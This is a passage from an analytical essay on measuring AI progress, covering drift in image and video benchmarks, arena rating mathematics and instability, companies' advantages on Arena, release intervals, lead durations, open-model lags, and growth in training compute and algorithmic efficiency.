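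Unlike an answer key, GenEval's judge is itself a model, and it doesn't improve as the generators do. A detector trained on ordinary photographs may miss a clock in an unusual style or from an odd angle and wrongly fail the picture. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2* (December 2025). GenEval's verdicts agreed well with people's when it came out, but for recent models they were off by as much as 17.7 percentage points. Because this error has grown as the generators improved, it distorts the measured pace.

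GenEval 2 has harder prompts that combine more objects, attributes and relations. Longer prompts give scores some room to rise again, because small error rates add up. A generator that gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently, will get all ten details of a prompt right only 60% of the time. The new scoring method has a vision-language model answer a question about each detail, then combines the answers. Kamath and colleagues expect this to drift less than a single overall judgment, since simple questions should stay within the model's ability for longer. The method still relies on a model as judge, though, so only later comparisons with human judgments can show how much it has drifted.

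### Tests for video

Video adds motion, so generators can fail in new ways, such as making objects vanish between frames or water flow uphill. VBench-2.0 scores video generators on human fidelity, creativity, controllability, physics and common sense, using language and vision models together with specialised detectors. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Veo 3 led with 66.7%, ahead of Vidu Q1 at 62.7% and Wan2.1 at 60.2%. CogVideoX-1.5 scored lowest of the ten models, at 53.4%. Even established generators struggled with complex stories and with keeping objects consistent.

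The benchmark is far from saturated, but these scores are a poor measure of the recent pace because no dated entry in the ranking is later than May 2025. By December 2026, the version of Veo 3 without sound ranked only 26th of the 51 video models on Arena.

Another test, Video-Bench, uses GPT-4o to score videos separately on qualities such as image quality and motion. Motion was the weakest area for nearly every model in Stanford HAI's chart. A single overall score can hide this weakness, because it can rise when individual frames look better even if the motion is still bad.

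Some video tasks have right answers. For example, a path through a maze must reach the exit without crossing a wall. Google DeepMind tested its generators on seven tasks that it could score numerically, and Veo 3 beat Veo 2 on all of them, according to Stanford HAI. This is good evidence that Veo 3 was better at more than pleasing viewers, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

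### How an arena turns votes into ratings

Arena ratings cover many more models. To turn visitors' blind votes into ratings, a site finds the set of ratings that best explains them all, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual chess-style scale, the chance that people choose model A over model B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. This is the same S-shaped curve as the item-response formula used for text benchmarks, with the opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. One unit in that formula corresponds to about 174 arena points.

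For example, Microsoft AI's MAI-Image-2.6 gained 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5. The exponent is −79/400, or about −0.2, and 10 to that power is 0.63. The chance that people prefer the newer model's picture is therefore 1/1.63, or 61%, and they would still prefer the older model's picture in about 39 of 100 comparisons. For prompts that require text in the picture, the gain was 91 points, which gives the newer model a 63% chance.

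On Artificial Analysis's site, the same two models are only 45 points apart, which means the higher-rated one is expected to win 56% of comparisons. Both sites could be right, because their visitors type different prompts and may care about different things. The size of an improvement therefore depends partly on who the users are and what they ask for.

Careless voting also makes gaps look smaller. Suppose careful voters prefer model A 90% of the time, a gap of 382 points. If half of all votes are random, A wins only 70% of the time and the gap shrinks to 147 points. In September 2025 Arena began to remove votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Such a filter can widen the gaps between models that haven't changed.

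### Why percentages of a rating mean little

Like the item-response formula, this one uses only differences, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary and giving a gap as a percentage is misleading.

Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top American chatbot led the top Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. If Arena had set its scale 1,000 points lower, the same gap would be 39/464, or 8.4%. The American model would still win about 56% of the time, so users would notice the same difference.

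Arena makes the same mistake on its own pages. MiniMax's H3, the best open-weight video model, is 85 points behind the leader and would win about 38% of comparisons with it, but Arena describes H3 as having 95% of the frontier score, which makes the two sound nearly equal.

In *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6*, Microsoft AI advertises the best "price-per-Elo" in the world for MAI-Image-2.6, using the name of the chess rating system. On Artificial Analysis's figures, MAI-Image-2.6 costs $38.90 per thousand pictures and has a rating of 1148, while the older MAI-Image-2.5-Flash costs $20 and has a rating of 1033. The older model is cheaper per point, but if 1,000 is subtracted from both ratings, the newer one is cheaper by more than half. Because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary, a buyer can't use price-per-Elo to compare the models.

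### Why ratings move when the models don't

OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 entered Arena's image ranking on 16 December 2025 with a rating of 1264 ± 7. On 9 January 2026 its rating was 1243 ± 5. It seemed to have lost most of its lead over Google within a month.

This shift more likely came from the first 8,871 votes being unlike the 30,369 that had come in by January than from changes in the pool of models. Such changes can shift ratings because voters' choices don't follow the formula perfectly. For example, a generator that is excellent at portraits but poor at lettering loses points when the pool fills up with rivals that are good at lettering. But the pool only grew from 37 models to 38 in those weeks, and the ratings of the two Google models ranked behind GPT Image 1.5 moved by no more than three points.

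GPT-Image-2's rating fell much further. In April 2026 Arena (2026) announced a rating of 1,512 and a record lead of 242 points over Google's best model, which implies that voters would choose GPT-Image-2 80% of the time. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) repeated the figure and attributed the lead to the way the model plans a picture before drawing it. In May, Arena replaced the rating with one that covered its full user base. By the end of October, the rating on Arena's list had fallen to 1,381, which was 124 points above the best Google model from before October and implies that voters would choose GPT-Image-2 about 67% of the time. The improvement was still large, but measuring the pace from launch announcements would have greatly overstated it.

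Early ratings aren't always too high. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported a preliminary video rating of 1,460 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, and Arena rated the model 1,457 in May.

A site's whole rating scale can also shift. Between June and September 2026, GPT Image 2's rating on Artificial Analysis's site fell by 168 points, from 1339 to 1171, while Nano Banana 2 fell by 131 and ERNIE Image by 254. In September, FLUX.2 [dev] was rated at exactly 1000 with no margin of error, which suggests that the site now defines its scale by that model. This change may explain part of the falls, but it would lower every rating by the same amount. Because the falls were unequal, the votes, the prompts or the method of calculation must have changed too.

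Arena has changed its rules several times. In 2026 it began removing duplicate votes on images and video, filtered out vague image prompts, and combined video votes from its website with those from the chat service Discord. Since March, only the person who wrote a video prompt can vote on the results. Arena publishes these changes, but ratings from before and after them are not strictly comparable.

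The safest way to measure progress is therefore to compare old and new models on a single day's list. All the ratings then come from the same calculation, so any shift of the whole scale cancels out.

### Companies can play the arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argue that large companies have advantages on Arena unrelated to the quality of their models. Companies could test several private versions of a chatbot and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Large companies also received far more of the data from user conversations. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%.

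Testing many versions raises the highest measured rating even if they are all equally good. Suppose each of 27 versions has the same true rating, and chance moves each measured rating up or down by about 5 points. The luckiest version will look about 10 points better than it is. This bonus should vanish as new votes come in after the release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the ratings of such models as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

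Conversation data from the arena have a more lasting effect. Singh and colleagues found that training on such conversations improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. As Stanford HAI notes, a high rank may therefore partly reflect training for the arena. New votes don't correct this, because the model really has become better at pleasing Arena's voters.

The study covers only chatbots, so it doesn't establish how large these effects are for images or video. The same incentives exist there, since image companies also advertise their Arena rankings. As with training for text benchmarks, these advantages would inflate the measured pace only if they had grown over time.

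The name of a ranking can also mislead. Stanford HAI's AI Index uses Arena's Vision ranking as evidence about image generation and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with about 1,285 points. But the models in its chart are chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and people rate them on how well they discuss pictures that users upload, so the chart is not evidence about the pace of image generators. Arena had removed requests for new pictures from the Vision data in September 2025 because the models there could not produce images. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led the actual image generation ranking with a score of 1,248, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026).

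### Four years of image ratings

Artificial Analysis lists 165 image models with their release months, which makes it possible to reconstruct the frontier from one list. These are the models that had the highest rating of any released up to that month, according to Artificial Analysis's ratings of September 2026:

| Released | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 542 |
| December 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 |
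| July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | 677 |
| September 2023 | DALL-E 3 | 776 |
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro] | 890 |
| November 2024 | FLUX1.1 [pro] Ultra | 893 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (v002) | 915 |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 | 1010 |
| September 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | 1028 |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 1100 |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1105 |
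| February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | 1124 |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | 1171 |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 |

The frontier rose 653 points in four years, or about 163 a year. At that pace, people would choose each year's best model over the previous year's about 72% of the time.

The rise looks uneven. The frontier gained 326 points in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 190 in 2025, then 90 in the first nine months of 2026. The slowdown in 2024 contrasts with text models, which seem to have sped up that year, but it depends on a single model. Without Midjourney v6, the frontier at the end of 2023 would have been DALL-E 3's 776, and the gain in 2024 would have been 139 points. The list also omits Midjourney's fourth version, released in November 2022, and its fifth, released in March 2023, so the frontier may have risen earlier than the table shows.

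The size of the recent gain depends on the arena. From GPT Image 1.5 to GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, the frontier rose 90 points on Artificial Analysis's scale and 191 on Arena's end-of-October list. The two sites don't always test a model at the same quality setting, which may explain part of the difference. On both, about three-quarters of the gain came between December and April, with GPT Image 2, and the rest between April and September. Since then the frontier has hardly moved. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst was one point ahead of version 2.5 in Arena's 3D category on 21 November and four points behind in its Art category on 29 November.

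These ratings are enough to estimate an average pace over four years, but they don't show that progress in image generators is accelerating, as three of Epoch AI's four measures did for text. A slowdown in ratings may not mean that generators are improving more slowly. Once both pictures in a comparison look like photographs and match a simple prompt, people choose by taste, and a better generator may win only slightly more than half the votes.

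### Two years of video ratings

The record for video is shorter. The table below lists the top rating in Arena's text-to-video ranking on six days in 2026, alongside the rating of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro as a fixed point of comparison.

| Date | Top model's developer | Top rating | Sora 2 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Google | 1370 | 1341 | 29 |
| 21 January | Google | 1379 | 1356 | 23 |
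| 27 January | Google | 1370 | 1370 | 0 |
| 6 March | Google | 1381 | 1367 | 14 |
| 12 May | ByteDance | 1457 | 1368 | 89 |
| 1 December | Google | 1541 | 1368 | 173 |

Sora 2 Pro's rating rose by 29 points between Arena's lists of January 12th and January 27th, while Arena was adding votes from its website. It then stayed within three points for the rest of the year, so the later rows are fairly comparable. The margins of error in January and March were as wide as 17 points, too wide to tell whether the frontier had moved, but by May it clearly had. In December, people would have chosen the leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, over Sora 2 Pro 73% of the time.

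Most of that rise came in one step, with Seedance 2.0. On Arena's December list, it is 112 points above Sora 2 Pro, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is 61 above that. The second arena, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, shows a jump of the same size. Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 share first place there at 1,211, and the best model released before them has 1,099.

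Older models on the May list extend the record further back. Most rows on Arena's page name only the developer, but most of the models can be identified from their order on the December list. Google's Veo 2, from December 2024, was rated about 1164 in May 2026, 293 points below Seedance 2.0. The frontier has risen another 61 points since May, for a total of about 350 points in two years, or 175 a year. This figure is rough because it combines two lists and relies on matching names to ratings.

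Some of this progress comes from adding sound. Arena ranks Veo 3 both with and without audio. By the same matching, the versions with sound scored about 1345 in May and the silent ones about 1250. Adding sound to the same generator therefore raised its score by roughly 90 points, about a quarter of the two-year gain. This is an improvement for anyone who wants a finished clip, but it doesn't mean the moving pictures got better. Sound can also change the order of the models. On Artificial Analysis, HappyHorse-1.0 is level with Seedance 2.0 when clips have sound and 84 points ahead when they don't.

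Ratings from different video rankings can't be combined into one series. In February 2026, the best model at animating a user's picture had 1402 points, according to Arena (2026), which was more than any text-to-video model had in March. But the two ratings aren't comparable, because each ranking has its own pool of models and its own scale.

### No equivalent of the ECI

Image and video generators have no established index comparable to the ECI. Such an index needs many usable tests, and most automatic tests for images either saturate or rely on judges that fall behind the generators. OpenEnvision Lab combines rankings from both arenas, based on more than 28 million votes, but shows the five categories separately. An arena puts all its models on one scale, but that scale is based only on votes, so a fault in the voting affects every rating and there are no other tests to reveal it.

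Rates of improvement in image and text generators can both be expressed as odds, but the comparison depends on how each rate is measured. At 163 arena points a year, the best image model's odds of beating a fixed rival grow 2.6-fold each year. At 14 ECI points a year, the best reasoning model's odds of success on a fixed task grow about 1.8-fold. The image figure depends on how consistently voters agree with one another, and the text figure on how sharply scores on one reference benchmark rise with ability. If half the voters in the image arena voted at random, the measured pace of image generators would drop below that of text generators, even with no change in the images.

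## Release intervals, leads and lags

The measured rate of improvement depends on the scale used to score models, so many accounts of the industry use days instead of points. The release interval is the time between one model and the next from the same developer or group of developers. The lead duration is how long a model stays at the frontier before another overtakes it. The lag is how much later one group of models reaches the same score as another. A company can release models more often or catch up with a rival without the frontier rising any faster, though people cite all three measures as signs that progress is speeding up.

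### Time between releases

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers release intervals for language models. It divides the years since 2022 into an early scaling period, a reasoning period from 2024 and an agentic period from 2025, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. The average time between leading releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling period to 120 in the reasoning period and 51 in the agentic period.

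The 51-day interval combines releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. Combining them shortens the interval even if neither company works faster. If each released a model every 102 days and they alternated, a new one would appear every 51 days. The averages also don't cover the same companies throughout. In the reasoning period, OpenAI and Google competed for first place, and Anthropic is missing from the charts.

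OpenAI's releases did speed up, though. By Epoch AI's dates, the six intervals between releases from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 totaled 336 days, an average of 56 days. The seven intervals from GPT-4 to GPT-5 averaged about 125 days, if GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 count as the main releases in between.

The pace depends on the size of the steps as well:

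pace = average gain per release ÷ average release interval.

OpenAI's models gained 23.8 points on the ECI from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 3.4 per release, and 11.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1.8 per release. Releases became 2.2 times as frequent, but the pace of improvement rose only from 9.9 to 12 points a year. Even the top of the 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's score would put the later pace at about 16 points a year, 1.6 times the earlier one. One of the new releases, GPT-5.1, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

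The gap between main versions of Midjourney's image generator grew from two months in 2022 to more than fifteen by 2025, or sixteen if counted from the day each version became the default. Midjourney's *Legacy Features* dates version 1 to February 2022, version 2 to April, version 3 to July and version 4 to November. Version 5 followed in March 2023. According to Midjourney's *Version*, version 6 came out on 20 December 2023 and version 7 on 3 April 2025. Version 8 followed more quickly, with a test release in March 2026.

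The long gap between Midjourney's versions 6 and 7 doesn't necessarily mean that its progress slowed, because companies choose their own version numbers and Midjourney released version 6.1 in between. A slowdown at Midjourney also wouldn't mean that image generators in general had slowed. By the month version 7 came out, other companies had raised the top score on Artificial Analysis's scale to 136 points above version 6's.

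### Why frequent releases can look like faster progress

A hypothetical laboratory's best model improves by exactly one point a month. The laboratory releases a model at the start of each of the first two years, then one every month from the start of the third year.

The best public score is 0 throughout the first year and 12 throughout the second. In the third year it rises from 24 to 35, averaging 29.5. The yearly average therefore rises by 12 points and then by 17.5, although the laboratory improves at the same speed throughout. In the fourth year the average rises by 12 again. The extra 5.5 points in the third year are a one-time gain, which occurs because the public no longer has to wait up to a year for each improvement.

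Epoch AI corrects for this by drawing straight lines between successive records, which gives a score for every day. In the example, the yearly averages are then 6, 18, 30 and 42, a rise of 12 points every year, so the false acceleration disappears.

Frequent releases also distort a trend line if every record-setting model counts as one point, because a year with many such models then influences the line more than a year with few. Using daily values avoids this by giving every day the same weight. For the same reason, Epoch AI calculated its forecasting errors both per release and per day. Its finding that text models had begun improving faster held for every way it prepared the data, so more frequent releases can't fully explain the acceleration.

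Interpolation can't correct for luck. A company that releases many models has more chances of a lucky score, as does one that tests many versions on an arena. Interpolation also assumes that ability rose steadily between releases, but a laboratory may have made most of its progress in a few weeks.

### How long a model stays in front

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus came out on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, and that the 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

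The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that rivals needed a year to match it, or that competition may have become much fiercer since. The article also reports 17 changes in the lead, but only nine of them put a different company in front, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 data. OpenAI often overtook its own models, so the total makes the contest look closer than it was.

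Leads are much longer when counted by company. OpenAI led for 200 days with o1-mini and o1, for 216 days with the models from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, and for 180 days with those from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. Google's two leads in between lasted 16 and 23 days. From the end of GPT-4's lead until Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, an OpenAI model led about 80% of the time. The seven-week median mostly reflects how often OpenAI replaced its own best model, along with a few short leads by other companies.

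Many of these changes were also too small to measure reliably. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top and acknowledges that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. If a lead ended only when the two models' intervals no longer overlapped, GPT-4 would have led until o1-mini appeared in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4's release.

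Refitting the index can also change the length of a lead. When Epoch AI published its lead durations, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. The September data reversed their order, so by that data GPT-5.5 Pro's lead lasted 47 days.

Leads have lasted longer among image generators. In Artificial Analysis's ratings, the models that ranked first between September 2022 and September 2026 led for a median of about three months before another model surpassed them. Midjourney v6 led the longest, for eight months. Arena's video lists are too far apart in time to measure how long individual models led.

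A long lead is some evidence about the pace, because the frontier stands still until another model beats the leader, but a short lead is much weaker evidence. Between 29 February and 20 June 2024, the top position on the ECI changed three times after Claude 3 Opus took it, and the frontier rose 3.5 points. Over the next six months the top position changed only twice, and the frontier rose 12.7 points. The pace was more than twice as fast in the period with the longer leads because the first reasoning models raised the frontier so much.

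### Two ways to measure a lag

To find out how far behind a model is, one can look up when the leaders first reached its score. The pseudonymous programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

lag = D − T,

where D is the model's release date and T is the date when a closed model first reached the same score or a higher one. This can be called the matching lag.

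Leaders improve in jumps, so the model that first reached the score may have gone well past it. An alternative is to take the strongest earlier leader that the new model beats and count from that leader's release. This can be called the overtaking lag. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores give these results for two Chinese open-weight models:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
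| ECI score | 139.72 | 157.33 |
| First closed model to reach that score | o1 (142.67), 17 December 2024 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55), 5 March 2026 |
| Matching lag | 34 days, or 1.1 months | 133 days, or 4.4 months |
| Strongest earlier leader it beats | o1-mini (136.64), 12 September 2024 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22), 5 February 2026 |
| Overtaking lag | 130 days, or 4.3 months | 161 days, or 5.3 months |

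Kimi K3 was four times as far behind as DeepSeek-R1 had been by the matching lag, but only a month further behind by the overtaking lag. The two lags always differ by the lead duration of the model that the newcomer beat, which was 96 days for o1-mini and 28 days for GPT-5.3 Codex. DeepSeek-R1 looks so close on the matching lag partly because OpenAI set a new record just before R1's release, after three months without one.

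The matching lag is therefore a low estimate and the overtaking lag a high one. If OpenAI's ability rose steadily between o1-mini and o1, it passed R1's score around the end of October 2024, so R1 was about 2.7 months behind. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 was about 4.9 months behind. On these middle estimates, the lag grew by roughly two months.

The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports both ends of this range but prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. This method gave a gap of 6.1 months for Kimi K3. A fitted line is less sensitive to the timing of any one release, but it can hide a real change. If Kimi K3 had been a breakthrough, a line fitted mostly to older Chinese models would have understated the improvement.

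Errors in the scores also affect the lag. The 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. At the low end, the first closed model to match it was GPT-5.2 Pro, released 7.1 months earlier, and at the high end it was GPT-5.5 Pro, released 2.8 months earlier. The lag moves in steps, so it can also stay the same when the score changes. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.53 for Kimi K3, nearly two points below Epoch AI's later figure, but still got lags of 4.4 and 5.3 months because the same two OpenAI models were just above and just below that score.

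DeepSeek-R1's matching lag is 1.1 months at every score in its interval, since all of those scores lie between o1-mini's and o1's. The figure is less certain than this suggests, because the intervals for o1-mini and R1 overlap slightly. If o1-mini was really better than R1, R1's matching lag was 4.3 months.

The choice of test can determine whether a lag appears to shrink or grow. yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores, and found that DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. On the ECI, the same formula puts DeepSeek-V3 3.4 months behind and GLM-5.2 6.9 months behind. The ECI may be the better guide to DeepSeek-V3, because yaroslavvb warns that the Intelligence Index uses today's hard benchmarks and ranks older, low-scoring models unreliably. Lags also differ between subjects.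 Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity index and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly.

Both definitions also apply to arena ratings and to single companies. Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2.6, from August 2026, has a rating of 1148 on Artificial Analysis. GPT Image 2 was the first to reach that level, in April, so Microsoft's matching lag was four months. The strongest earlier leader that MAI-Image-2.6 beat was Nano Banana 2, from February, so Microsoft's overtaking lag was six months.

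### Averages over many days

A model's lag is smallest on the day it is released, and then grows by a day every day until the followers release something better. DeepSeek-V3 had a matching lag of 3.4 months when it came out on 26 December 2024. By 19 January the best open-weight model was 4.2 months behind. R1 appeared the next day and the lag fell to 1.1 months. Measuring only on release days therefore leaves out the growth in the lag between releases.

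Epoch AI avoids this by measuring the lag on every day of a period and taking the average. For each day, it finds the best open-weight model, then looks for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redraws the benchmark scores at random many times and refits the index each time. If the open-weight model beats the leader in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch considers it to have plausibly caught up.

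This test is lenient, since a model can pass it while scoring lower in 95% of the refits. It gave an average lag of four months for open-weight models in the first five months of 2026. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher. The extra two months come entirely from the definition of catching up, so a change between published averages means little unless both used the same test.

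### Why closeness is not pace

The lag between two groups can stay the same however fast they improve. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and progress at the frontier sped up considerably over that period.

If the frontier rises steadily, the distance in points is roughly the pace multiplied by the lag. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 ECI points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, and about 8 points when it rises by 14. A follower that stays seven months behind while the leaders speed up will therefore fall further behind in points, even though it has sped up as much as they have. The growing distance in points could be mistaken for a failure to keep pace, but the constant lag in months would not show that both groups were moving faster.

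A lag can also shrink because the leaders have slowed down, so interpreting a change in it requires knowing the pace of each group.

A lag also only measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Kimi K3's lag was about five months. But on scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic launched it, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The forward gap is longer because Chinese models were improving more slowly on these trends. It is also a forecast, and a single strong release could prove it wrong.

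### Release dates and completion dates

Release histories record when the public could first use a model, which may be months after the developer had it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, 218 days before its release. If OpenAI had released it immediately and Anthropic had kept to its own schedule, GPT-4 would have led for about nineteen months instead of twelve.

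A model's announcement and release dates can also differ. Epoch AI's data list o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. By release date, o1's lead is the second-longest on Epoch's list, but by publication date, o3 ended it after three days. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from July 2025, was 3.3 months behind o3's release but 7.1 months behind its publication. OpenAI may have improved o3 between the two dates, so the true lag could be anywhere from 3.3 to 7.1 months.

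Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company launched Mythos Preview on 7 April as part of a project called Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model derived from Mythos, came out on 9 June. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, which puts Fable's release 114 days later.

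A shrinking delay between a model's completion and its release makes progress look faster, while a constant delay moves every date equally and doesn't change the measured pace. From the release of GPT-4 to that of Claude Fable 5, the frontier rose 36.3 points in 1,183 days, or 11.2 points a year. If the delay fell from 218 days to 114, the same rise took 1,287 days by completion date, or 10.3 points a year. The shorter delay would have inflated the pace by about 9%, which is too little to explain the acceleration in text models. This estimate uses one assumed date and treats Mythos and Fable as equally capable.

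Lags are more vulnerable, since they are short and compare developers with different habits:

lag in completion = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If OpenAI held GPT-5.4 Pro for three months before release and Moonshot AI held Kimi K3 for one, the matching lag would be 6.4 months when measured from completion, instead of 4.4. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the lag in this way. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are not new, since GPT-4's delay was longer than Fable's. This reply is weak because they time the recent lags using the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they give no completion date for either.

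Companies also withhold some of their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, as Epoch AI notes. This lowers the public frontier, but it changes a matching lag only if a withheld model reached the follower's score before any released model did. An unreleased model far above Kimi K3 wouldn't change Kimi K3's 4.4-month lag if OpenAI built it after GPT-5.4 Pro, but it would lengthen the time Moonshot needs to match the best model in existence.

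Outsiders can seldom check how good the withheld models are. When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses, he acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Cotra and Denain's chart plots even those figures by release date, although pretraining ends some time before a release. If OpenAI shortened that delay in 2026, the chart would make the loss appear to fall faster than it did. For example, if the delay shrank by four months over the nine months after February, the fall would have taken thirteen months when measured by the dates pretraining finished. The logarithm of perplexity would then have dropped by about 0.11 a year instead of 0.156, still roughly five times as fast as before.

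## From inputs to causes

Rivalry can change the pace only by changing the direct inputs or by leading a company to release a finished model sooner. An earlier release moves the public frontier forward once, by however long the company would otherwise have held the model back, so a lasting change of pace has to come from the inputs.

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's economic growth among inputs such as labour and machinery. They attribute any growth that the measured inputs don't explain to better technology. Researchers do much the same for language models, measuring training compute and attributing the remaining improvement to algorithmic efficiency.

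### Growth in compute

There are two common ways to estimate the compute of a training run. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, researchers multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, which is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by their effective speed and the length of the run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips can finish the run in about 17 days.

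Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Some of this growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that they had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, and expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that are probably uneconomic, so further growth would have to come from more or faster chips.

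The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories still don't use most of the world's AI compute. But as their share rises, their growth will depend more on chip production.

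This limits what competition between companies can achieve. When companies bid against one another for a fixed number of chips, they only raise the price and change who gets them. There were signs of such a shortage in the spring of 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the price of compute had risen 30% in four months, after historically falling by about 30% a year. Higher prices can lead manufacturers to make more chips, but new factories take years to build.

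### Growth in efficiency

"Effective compute" combines growth in compute and improvements in algorithms in one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase an older model's compute, while keeping its algorithms, to match a newer model. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold. The definition allows the developer about three months to adapt the old algorithms to the larger amount of compute.

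Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from benchmark scores. They assumed that ability on their scale rises with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k · ln(compute) + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b covers everything else. From Meta's LLaMA models, a family that comes in several sizes, they estimated k at 0.18. They estimated that b rose by 0.30 a year. To get the same yearly gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5. Reaching a given score therefore took about a fifth as much compute as the year before.

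On these figures, a fivefold yearly increase in compute adds 0.18 × ln 5, or 0.29 units of ability, so compute and efficiency would each account for about half of the improvement.

The 95% interval for the fivefold gain is wide, from 2 to 10. With k taken from the LLaMA 2 family, the estimate is fourfold and the interval runs from 1 to 10, so the data are consistent with no gain in efficiency. Better training data and training for particular benchmarks also raise b, though neither is a better algorithm.

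The calculation also assumes that k is constant, so a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in huge ones. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that the largest savings depend on the size of the training run. Two changes account for 88% of the gains that it reconstructs at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move to transformers from LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. The 88% figure relies on extrapolation to larger runs.

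Suppose a new method halves the compute that a small model needs, but cuts it to a quarter for a model trained with 100 times as much. If a company already uses the method and increases its compute 100-fold, its efficiency gain from the method doubles without it inventing anything. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress is then a result of spending, and the companies with the most compute benefit most.

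All of these estimates are for language models, so they can't be used for image or video generators, which differ in architecture and training data. A breakdown for images would need a family of generators that one company trained by the same method at several sizes. It would also need the training compute of the leading systems, which their developers rarely publish.

### How much could rivalry add?

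Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Suppose also that without rivalry, spending would be lower and compute would grow only 2.5-fold.

| Invented case | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Time to make what was a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rivalry | 4× | 3× | 12× | 12 months |
| Without rivalry, efficiency unchanged | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 14.8 months |
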